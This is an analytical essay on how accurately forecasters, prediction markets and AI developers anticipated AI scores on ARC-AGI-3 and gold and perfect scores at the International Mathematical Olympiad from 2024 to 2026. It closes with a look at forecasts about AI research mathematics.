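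One of the leading 2026 entries combined ideas from both sides of the 2024 argument. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of an open-source language model write and test programs for the puzzle's rule, and another step inspects and revises their answers. This is recognisably Greenblatt's method with a much better model. It is also close to what Chollet had asked for, since the programs are code that the system can run. Frieder credits no single component for the score.

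### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize dropped the old format for its next test, ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The model plays a series of small games on a coloured grid without being told the rules or the goal. It has to press buttons, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did.

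At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long conversations.

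Part of that jump came from the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized this setup in July, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense its long history. The same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of about 99% with existing models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. Their score isn't comparable with the verified results, because it is on the published games and because they used a stronger model to rerun the games that went badly, then kept the better score. Even so, 7.78%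 was far below the limit of what AI could do that July.

Better models also raised scores. On the unchanged standard software, the best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months. By early December, Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that ranking with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard software and 100% with OpenAI's features on. The best contest entry reached 72.56% on limited hardware, and the $700,000 grand prize for this version remains unclaimed.

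Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had also predicted that a machine might eventually finish the games in this test but would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With OpenAI's features switched on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong and said that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

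AI took about five years to beat the first version of the test, about one year to beat the second, and less than six months to beat the third, if the 99.9% counts. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize doesn't think that has happened, since its games have fixed rules and clear endings, which most of life lacks. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

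## July 2024 to July 2025: from silver to gold at the Olympiad

Forecasters had clearer warning of an Olympiad gold than of either of o3's scores. In July 2024, a year before the gold medals, two specialised systems together scored 28 points, one point below the gold cutoff, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

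### The silver medal of 2024

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's search method and looks for a proof in Lean step by step. The model trains on each proof that passes Lean's check, which helps it with harder problems. Mathematicians have written too little in Lean to train such a model well, so Google had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on each problem, proved some of them, and learned from those proofs until it could solve the original.

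The systems had more help than a student gets: hand-translated problems and up to three days for a solution, although one took only minutes.

Epoch AI also thought AlphaProof's best result, its solution to Problem 6, was less interesting than it looked. The problem, which only five contestants solved, was to prove that every function with a certain property also has another one. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof, whereas a person would build up general facts about such functions.

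That approach failed on the two combinatorics problems. In one, a snail called Turbo must cross a grid of 2,024 rows. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no two monsters share a column, and meeting one sends Turbo back to the top. The question is how many attempts he needs in the worst case. The answer is only three, but finding it takes insight rather than persistence. Epoch AI later gave this problem to o4-mini 100 times and never got a correct solution.

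Jiang (2025), in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, started a discussion among Lean users. One participant called the score of 28 points "morally" gold, arguing that a student who had solved four problems would surely have picked up a point on the other two. Joseph Myers, who had marked the systems' solutions with Timothy Gowers, disagreed. He said partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and the most obvious ideas may earn nothing.

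### Forecasts for 2025

The silver medal seems to have brought forecasts forward by years. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had expected gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. In Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), which opened a week after Google's announcement, the median forecast was December 2025. Only 21 people took part. Their question was harder than the tournament's, because the gold had to go to a language model that the public could use.

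Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. The AI had to keep to the human time limits without internet access, but it could use any amount of hardware and write its proofs in Lean or ordinary language. Stored copies of the page show the price at four stages. The last column gives the surprise for someone who held that forecast when the AI won gold.

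| Date of the price | Traders | Chance of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2025 | 52 | 77% | 0.4 bits |
| Undated | 142 | 69% | 0.5 bits |
| April 2025 or later | 216 | 52% | 0.9 bits |
| By 1 July 2025 | 294 | 44% | 1.2 bits |

So the forecast got worse as the contest approached, while AI was improving. Months passing without news can't explain the fall in the price of "gold by the end of 2025", because this market depended on a single contest in July that hadn't happened yet.

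One cause was the performance of public models on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had people mark the models' proofs on the March 2025 problems. The leading models scored under 5%, and traders on Manifold quoted this result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which MathArena tested a little later, got about 25%. One trader blamed the models' training, which relied mostly on problems with short answers.

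The price should have depended much less on this, because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were also eligible and had already solved four problems together. The worry was that Google had not published an AlphaProof result on the USAMO or the Putnam, the main American university contest. Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons, including cost and lack of interest. On 28 June, the mathematician Patrick Massot told other Lean users that the AlphaProof team didn't want to compete, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this could be a bluff.

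Epoch AI's essay gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. A trader might have accepted that figure but seen only a 50% chance that Google would release one, and a separate 10% chance of gold for language models. The trader's estimate of the chance of an AI gold would then be 1 − (1 − 0.70 × 0.50) × (1 − 0.10), or about 42%. The 50% and 10% are invented, but the example shows that a market price in the forties was compatible with a high opinion of AlphaProof if traders doubted that Google would release a result.

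Jiang was more confident. On the same day in June, he expected Google's internal system to score at least 30 points and probably closer to 42. He predicted 8 to 21 points for the best general language models.

Other markets are hard to compare with this one because their terms differed. One trader noted that real-money markets stood at about 30% when Manifold was near 70%, and another replied that those markets were probably about open-source AI. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a contest for open-source models. Some traders bought "yes" there at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, a price that greatly understated the chance of an AI scoring gold. On Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, nine traders put the chance at 12%.

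### Thirteen points for the public models

The last public evidence before the gold medals also wrongly suggested that AI was far from gold. MathArena gave the 2025 Olympiad problems to public models soon after the contest and summed up the result as "Not Even Bronze". According to Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, which is about 13 of the 42 points.

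Even this result was more than the models could achieve unaided. MathArena tested each model four times per problem, and each time the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them in a knockout tournament to choose one. Gemini solved problem 3 and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. MathArena thought the gaps in those two solutions were fairly small and that models could improve a lot soon.

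OpenAI announced its gold-medal-level score on 19 July, and Google followed two days later. A commenter who looked back at the Manifold market recalled a probability of about 40% just beforehand. A result with that probability carries 1.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than a coin toss, so the gold was only mildly surprising to people who had followed the market.

The way it happened was more surprising. Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both companies' models solved problem 3, giving the forecast a log score penalty of 4.3 bits, although this problem 3 was unusually easy. Epoch AI's 70% forecast for AlphaProof was not tested, because Google announced a result from a language model instead. Google's 2024 announcement had hinted at this by mentioning an experimental system,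 built on Gemini, that worked in ordinary language and had shown "great promise" on that year's problems.

### Two scores of 35

Both models scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, on problems 1 to 5. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model that it did not plan to release for several months. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, read the official problem statements, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which also worked in ordinary language and under the same time limit.

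Neither company published enough for anyone to rebuild its system. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than methods specific to the Olympiad. His colleague Noam Brown said that the team had found ways to make models much better at hard-to-verify tasks, and that this model could think for hours, compared with seconds for o1. The team did not disclose how the training rewarded good proofs when no program can check them. Brown also said that the team had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, so "general-purpose" describes the method better than the data.

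Google disclosed a little more. Luong and Lockhart write that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers. Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart do not make clear whether the model could consult the collection during the contest. Brown said OpenAI's model did not look anything up.

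Google's system may be less specialised than the hints make it sound, because students also train for years on past problems and general advice. Hints about the 2025 problems themselves would be a much bigger concern, but nothing suggests that the system received any.

Google and OpenAI differed more in how their proofs were graded. The IMO coordinators who mark students' work graded Google's proofs by the same criteria. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the markers found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and then all had to agree on the score.

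OpenAI's total of 35 was exactly the gold cutoff, so it would have missed gold if it had lost one point on any of its five proofs. The proofs were also full of clipped phrases and missing words. One Lean user couldn't understand them and worried that the score depended on how charitable the marker was. However, OpenAI published the proofs so others could check them. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader of several of the AI proofs found them complete, though OpenAI's were oddly worded. OpenAI's result is probably sound, but Google's score has better support.

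Even Google's phrase "officially graded" drew an objection from one of the contest's graders, who wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims were "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is very different from submitting them through channels that all the officials endorse. The grader also wanted someone outside the AI companies to set the conditions publicly.

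The timing of the companies' announcements caused a separate dispute. Myers reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results before the closing party, as OpenAI had done. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

The 2025 exam suited the models. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy for the contest and 50 is brutal. The table gives his ratings and Epoch AI's assessment of how the two models did.

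| Problem | Subject | Rating | The models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Correct, with a lot of algebra for one geometric step |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Correct, by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Correct, much as a person would do it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Correct, much as a person would do it |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Correct, much as a person would do it |
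| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No solution |

Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than those AI had solved before.

The easy exam helped the models less than this suggests, because it helped the students too. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a post on Chen's blog, reports that 45 contestants tied at 35 points. If one of the five problems the models solved had been harder, they might have scored 28, but the gold cutoff would probably have been lower too.

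Chen, who helped to mark problem 3, solved it himself within an hour and concluded from that that the cutoffs would be high. The problem concerns a rule f that assigns a positive whole number f(n) to each positive whole number n. For all a and b, f(a) must divide b^a − f(b)^f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c times n for any such rule.

Trying particular values of a and b solves most of it. Setting b = a shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying primes then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, in which case c = 1 is enough, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose some odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1, so r does too. That is impossible because r divides r^n. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2.

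Setting b = 3 now shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. For n = 4, 3^n − 1 is 80, and the largest power of 2 that divides 80 is 16, which is 4n. A similar calculation shows that f(n) never exceeds 4n. A rule with f(4) = 16 exists, so c = 4. Both models' proofs follow roughly this route.

The models had more trouble with problem 1, the easiest for humans. It is about covering a triangle of points with straight lines. The key step is to notice that if the triangle is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, which Chen explains in a sentence. No public model solved the problem in MathArena's tests. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes the step obvious to people.

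Problem 6 requires much more of that intuition. Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

She can cover the full grid with 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 under the obvious plan of leaving the squares on one diagonal uncovered. On a four-by-four grid, the diagonal plan takes 6 tiles, but an arrangement based on the same idea as the better one takes 5. It leaves uncovered the second square in the top row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the last. One two-by-two tile then fits in the middle, with four two-square tiles around it like the blades of a pinwheel.

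After finding that pattern, the solver must also prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles, and there are too many arrangements to check one by one. Plugging in values, the key to problem 3, doesn't help here. Epoch AI concluded from the published scores that no language model had even found the right number of tiles. Of the 630 students, 569 got zero on the problem and six solved it, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

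OpenAI's model submitted no solution to problem 6. Wei said that it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. This is useful because a mathematician who has to check every wrong proof presented as correct saves little time. Epoch AI thought reliability was the real advance in the 2025 results. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and its proofs for the five problems it solved had no gaps.

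### What the conditions do to a score

Terence Tao, an Olympiad gold medallist himself, warned against comparing OpenAI's model directly with the students, as many readers did on the day of the announcement. He asked people to imagine a team of six students taking the contest under easier rules. They might get several days per problem, or have the problems rewritten in a more convenient form. They might use textbooks and computers, work together, or get hints from their team leader. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might then reliably win gold.

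Choosing among many attempts has a particularly large effect. A system that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.8^32) of producing at least one correct solution in 32 attempts, so it will almost always solve the problem if it can recognise the correct solution.

Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results if the company had not disclosed its method before the contest. He added that he was not referring to any single result. Myers and Kevin Buzzard had raised similar points three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, in the discussion that Jiang started. Myers wanted coordinators to mark the AI proofs, and he wanted the AI, not its developers, to choose which attempts to submit. Buzzard worried that companies with poor scores would say nothing.

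Tao's list describes the 2024 silver medal well, since AlphaProof had extra days, rewritten problems and a proof checker. Much less of it applies to the 2025 results, because both companies kept to the time limit and used the official problem statements, and OpenAI ruled out tools. But neither company said how much computation it used, how many attempts ran in parallel or how the system chose its final proof. The limit of four and a half hours is a weak one, because a company can run as many copies of its model at once as it can afford.

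In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar says that the IMO cannot validate the methods, how much computation was used, whether humans were involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could confirm only that the proofs were correct.

Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they changed little. He argued that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of these advantages, so the conditions matter for comparing models but not for deciding whether the result was remarkable. He also saw nothing unfair in running many copies at once, since an AI can do the same on a real problem.

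That reply works for the question forecasters had been asking, whether any AI could produce gold-level proofs within the time limit. Any failures that other companies kept quiet don't change the fact that two succeeded. Tao's objection is stronger against claims about how good the models are. Predicting how a gold-level model will do on the next problem, or what it will cost, requires the details that the companies left out.

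### Gold from public models, and full marks in 2026

Outsiders soon got similar scores from publicly available models. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that a UCLA professor said he had reached gold level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had scored 31% in MathArena's test. He had not trained it further. His software had the model write a solution, then repeatedly look for errors and correct them.

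In an early version, the instructions suggested induction for problem 1 and coordinates for problem 2. These are small hints, but choosing a method is part of solving a problem. A later version solved the same five problems with any of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. These tests were run after the solutions were public, so they are weaker evidence than a result from the day of the contest. They still suggest that traders who lowered their estimates of AI's chances because of public models' low scores were underestimating those models. If such a result counts, the market on models published before the contest should have resolved to yes, and a forecast of 12% would have had a log loss of 3.1 bits.

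A year later, the remaining question was whether AI could get full marks. In July 2025, Alexander Wang, a student with three gold medals, had put the chances at "50-50". The 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and the cutoff for gold was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The cutoff was six points lower than in 2025, so the students evidently found the exam harder. Only seven of the 666 contestants got all 42 points, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

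Claude Opus 5 also got 42, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test in more detail than either company had given in 2025. The model had no tools and could write at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. Anthropic collected four independent solutions to each problem, and three other AI models marked all 24 as correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each solution seven points. Anthropic had to rerun at least one attempt that hit the length limit, using a setting with less thinking.

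Anthropic ran this test itself after the contest, and most of the markers were AI models, including two of Anthropic's own. But all four solutions to every problem were correct, so the score can't be the result of picking the best attempt, which was one of Tao's main concerns. The model's training data also ended in May 2026, two months before the contest.

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the two Chinese companies with perfect scores that year, received the problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said that it had to submit its solutions within a time limit and without human help, and that the IMO's organisers graded them. Olympiad gold had also become cheap. Cline, a company that makes coding software, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) that a DeepSeek model achieved a gold-level score on the 2026 problems for 12 cents.

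## What the developers expected of their own systems

Developers could see their models' unpublished scores, while outside forecasters had only published results. Yet there is no known case of a developer publishing a probability or date in advance for o3's scores or for Olympiad gold. Before the results, developers spoke publicly mostly about the direction of progress, and nearly everything more specific comes from interviews they gave afterward.

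Such recollections can be biased in either direction. People who have just succeeded tend to remember being more confident than they were, but a company gains from describing its result as a breakthrough that astonished its own staff. It's hard to know which bias shaped a particular remark.

### What OpenAI's researchers said before o3

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. The most useful public record from the months between is Sequoia Capital's 2 October podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

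Brown said that o1 mattered more for what it meant for the future than for what it could do. Developers had barely used longer thinking time to improve models, so he thought the ceiling was "a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". He was responding to a common worry at the time that AI was reaching a plateau because training ever larger models had become expensive. The o3 results supported his view within three months.

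Brown was more cautious about speed. When the interviewers asked what might hold back test-time compute, he recalled that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made it clear that more data and hardware would produce much better models, yet getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had still taken years. He expected a similar challenge in scaling up thinking time. A listener would have correctly expected models to improve, but probably at too slow a pace, since o3 arrived eleven weeks later. However, Brown was comparing the difficulty of the engineering work and gave no date, so o3 didn't prove him wrong.

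Lightman hoped that longer thinking would keep improving o1 at what it already did well. One of his former mathematics professors had praised the model for finding a proof that no AI had found before. Lightman thought it would be a breakthrough if a model could prove small lemmas for research mathematicians. He said that nobody yet knew how thinking time related to success on very hard theorems, and that some unsolved problems might take a model a thousand years.

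These remarks are weak evidence of what OpenAI privately expected. OpenAI was probably already working on o3 when the three researchers spoke, since the model came so soon afterwards. They could not discuss unreleased models freely, so they may have known much more than they said.

They were more open about how they had come to believe in o1. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics. He had been waiting to see a model notice its own mistake and go back, and had come to feel that he never would, because a language model only predicts one token after another. Then a newly trained model beat all the team's specialised systems on their mathematics tests, and its chains of thought contained remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong." Akkaya, who had joined the company to work on robots, said she had been wrong several times about the path to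 AGI. Brown had argued from the start for letting models think longer, but he too said the way to get there had never been clear. Lightman became convinced only when he saw the test results. Something similar happened with the Olympiad.

### Two-to-one against gold

Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu recalled the run-up to the Olympiad in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview from 30 July 2025, eleven days after they announced the result.

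In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought that 2025 was "really unlikely". He didn't say which year he joined, so it is unclear how far ahead he was forecasting. He had already underestimated progress at least once, in his 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark. The ideas behind the gold-medal model started coming together about six months before the interview. Brown remembered a fair amount of scepticism inside the company, though everyone agreed that Wei should be free to try. The first encouraging sign was progress on hard-to-verify tasks. A core team of three made the final push in about two months, relying on models and infrastructure that many others at OpenAI had built.

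Around the middle of May, about two months before the contest, Brown told another OpenAI researcher that he was willing to bet on gold. The colleague answered that there was "really no chance" and that he would gladly take two-to-one odds against it.

In a bet on those terms, Brown stakes $100 on gold and the colleague stakes $200 against it. If the model wins gold, the colleague pays $200, and if it doesn't, he collects $100. If he thinks the chance of gold is p, his expected profit in dollars is

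100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 100 − 300p.

This is positive only if p is less than one third. At exactly one third he would expect to break even, and at one half he would expect to lose $50. Someone who would gladly accept the bet must therefore put the chance of gold below one third. (The phrase could also describe a bet in which the sceptic wins two dollars for each one he risks, which would suit anyone who put gold below two thirds. But Brown himself explained it as "less than one-third chance".)

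The colleague's estimate of the chance of a gold medal was at most one third, and "really no chance" suggests it was much lower. The medal would have brought the colleague 1.6 bits of surprise if that estimate was one third, and 4.3 bits if it was 5%. Brown would have profited on average only if the chance was above one third, so his own estimate was presumably higher.

They never made the bet, because the colleague thought it would be "bad vibes" to bet against his own company's team. He therefore had no money at stake, and his opinion was reported by the man who would have won. It also can't be compared directly with the Manifold price, which was around 50% that spring, because those traders were betting on any company's AI, including Google's, while the colleague was judging only OpenAI's model. Still, working at OpenAI did not give him a noticeably better forecast than the public had.

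Hsu remembered the mood as not "super optimistic". A month or two before the contest, she said, the model still had to improve quite a bit. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), she said the team ran the model on an internal test set, which took a long time because the model was now thinking for hours. When Wei graded the answers, the progress made Hsu think that gold might be within reach. She did not say when this happened.

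By the time of the contest, Wei said, the team felt it had "a strong shot" at gold but not "a lock". Part of the remaining doubt was about the exam, because neither the problems nor the medal cutoff could be known in advance. Some sets of problems would suit the models better than the students, while hard combinatorics would be the worst case for the models. Wei thought the 2025 exam fell somewhere in the middle. In May, the doubt had mostly been about whether the model would be good enough.

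In the announcement posts that Willison quotes, Brown wrote that people at a leading AI company "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". But he said this result was so new that it surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Some of that surprise probably reflects only how slowly news travels within a company, since three people were following the tests closely and most of their colleagues presumably were not. It makes little sense to ask what OpenAI as a whole expected in May, because Brown would have bet on gold and a colleague thought it had no chance.

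### What Google DeepMind expected

Google DeepMind's staff spoke confidently after the silver medal of July 2024 but gave no date. The closest thing to a company forecast is a reporter's paraphrase, in a news report carried by Machine Learning Times (2024), that the company now considered itself on the verge of beating the world's top school students at mathematics. Taken literally, this hadn't happened a year later, when 26 students scored higher than the two gold-medal models. David Silver, who led the company's work on reinforcement learning, called the silver medal a "step-change in the history of mathematics", according to GZERO Media's *Google’s own mathlete*. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research, told the reporter of *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof*, "We want to be perfect", which is an ambition with no timescale.

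No forecast of a gold medal made before July 2025 has come to light from Silver, Thang Luong, who led the 2025 effort, or Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Two earlier remarks hint at what the company expected. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its natural-language system showed promise on Olympiad problems, and Patrick Massot's comment in June 2025 that a gold would surprise nobody suggests confidence among the AlphaProof team. But Massot's comment was second-hand and concerned a different system from the one that won gold.

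A month after the gold, Luong told Lam (2025), in *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*, that he had once thought AI would take a long time to solve Olympiad problems. He did not say when he thought so. He said his team already had a strong system shortly before the contest, but he wanted to change how it was trained and give it much more computing power, which Google was short of. He showed three other teams and senior leaders, including Hassabis, evidence that the change would help, and they approved it at once. The team then had one week to put in a new training algorithm. Luong said that everything could have collapsed if the algorithm had failed, and that the results exceeded expectations.

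Yi Tay, one of four people who jointly ran the training, gave a similar account six months later in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026). Training the contest model took about a week. Tay said "nobody really knew" whether it would win gold, partly because the cutoff depends on how the students do, and he followed the students' scores. He called the researchers' reaction "a pat on the back kind of surprise", meaning they were pleased with how far they had come in a year. Tay had joined the effort only for the training and said he knew nothing about the contest's mathematics, so his account is better evidence of how the researchers felt than of how likely the model was to win gold.

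If Luong and Tay remember correctly, Google's winning model was finished only days before the contest. Anyone at Google who forecast its score in May had to guess what a training method not yet in use would achieve. What looks like poor foresight is therefore partly due to the speed of the work, since a team that can change its model substantially in a week must also predict its own next ideas when it forecasts two months ahead.

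Google's decisions are also evidence, and they don't depend on anyone remembering how they felt. The company had two specialised systems that had come within a point of gold, but it entered a language model instead. Tay's interviewer called this bold, because improving the older systems a little looked safer. Tay's reason was that if a general model couldn't win Olympiad gold, it was hard to see how it could lead to AGI. The choice is therefore better evidence of what Google wanted to learn than of what it expected. The company also kept developing the specialised systems, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported progress on them alongside the gold.

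OpenAI had three people work on the project for two months, which would have been worth trying even with a 10% chance of gold. The diversion of scarce computing power to the project in the final week is better evidence that the leaders considered gold a serious possibility.

### Foreseeing an ability and detecting it

Developers foresee an ability if they give it a reasonable probability before any model has it, and detect it if they find it by testing a model that already has it, ideally before anyone outside the company can use that model. Brown said that insiders usually know months ahead, and that this result surprised many of them anyway. His two remarks can support opposite conclusions about how far to trust developers.

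The pessimistic conclusion is that a company whose own researchers can't predict a result two months ahead can't promise to know when a more dangerous ability will arrive. The Olympiad should have been easy to predict, because it has a fixed date, decades of past papers and a clear scoring system, and a team was working directly towards it. A dangerous ability might have none of these advantages. For example, a model might become good at breaking into computer systems as a side effect of training to write better code, with nobody watching for it.

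A defender of the companies can answer that safety doesn't require anyone to predict the date. A 30% estimate isn't proved wrong when the event happens, and it's high enough to justify preparing. Suppose a company starts work on safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance of a dangerous ability within two months. Brown's estimate in May would easily have met that threshold. His colleague's would have met it if it was 30%, but not if "really no chance" meant 2%. The answer therefore works only if the company acts on the estimates of the people closest to the work, or of its most worried experts, without waiting for its staff to agree.

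Epoch AI argued that the gold medal revealed little new ability. If so, a careful reader of published results had good reason to expect gold. But this is easier to see in hindsight, since Epoch AI itself had not expected language models to do so well.

The optimistic conclusion is that a company doesn't need to forecast its models' abilities well if it tests them thoroughly before release. OpenAI found out what its model could do by testing it in private, and Wei said at the announcement that the company would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Hsu confirmed to Scientific American that the new methods were not in GPT-5. About four months also passed between o3's announcement and its release. If the ability had been dangerous, OpenAI could have used those months to add safeguards or decide against a release. But this reasoning assumes that the harm comes only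 from people outside the company, and a company's own staff may use a new model long before the public can.

The team also detected this ability partly because it was looking for exactly that, with an internal test set of proofs and a former contestant to grade them. Akkaya had told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that "one needs to know what to test the model on", and that there were probably tests nobody was running yet. In the same interview, Lightman described releasing o1 as a way of learning what it could and couldn't do, including things its makers did not fully understand. Releasing a model is a sensible way to find out that it is good at brainstorming about cancer research, a use that users reported, but a bad way to find out that it is dangerous.

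Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most awkward case for the optimists. The public could use it before the Olympiad. It fell far short of gold in MathArena's test, but within weeks the UCLA professor reported gold-level solutions from the same model. If his result is even roughly right, people outside Google had access to a gold-level model before anyone had detected the ability.

For the same reason, limiting how long a released model can think gives only partial protection. Epoch AI noted that the public version of Deep Think was not the model that won gold. Tay explained that the public version used less computation per question because of cost, while some mathematicians got the full contest settings. Users can make up some of the difference by running a weaker version many times and having it check the results. A developer's tests are reassuring only if the testers try at least as hard to get results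 from the model as its most determined users will.

Such tests will take longer as models think for longer. Brown told Sequoia Capital that running a model for an hour and a half was no problem, but that testing one that thinks for a month takes a month. He and Wei used 1,500 hours as a rough figure for a piece of research mathematics. A single attempt would then last about two months, as long as the team's final push for gold.

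## After the gold: forecasts about research mathematics, and the proofs of 2026

Wei argued that AI still had far to go because a research result takes a person about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as the roughly 1.5 hours needed for an Olympiad problem. He called the Millennium problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, "very far away". By July 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of them. Fourteen months later an OpenAI model solved another, and two months after that a mathematician working with Claude solved a third.

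### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 Epoch AI asked Tao, Gowers, Chen and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, about the future of mathematical research. All four thought AI could in principle do such research without people. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans in "about ten years or so", but was confident only that it would take more than one year and less than a hundred. He gave little weight to colleagues who said AI would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him the same about chess computers.

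Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. He expected mathematicians to need a lot of experience working with AI first, though he agreed that something like a Manhattan Project might automate research within a decade. He pointed out that models have only about a dozen relevant papers to learn from on many research topics, and that they were bad at learning from an approach that had failed. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their failed attempts, so the models had seen few examples of such learning. Epoch AI mentioned reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used for o1, as a possible remedy that none of the four had brought up.

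Two days after OpenAI's gold medal, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who had contributed to FrontierMath, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Like Wei, he compared the hour and a half for an Olympiad problem with the months or years that good research takes. He thought the obstacles included long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon.

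Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician visiting Google DeepMind, was more optimistic after the gold medals. He thought mathematicians were less than a year from using AI on unsolved research problems.

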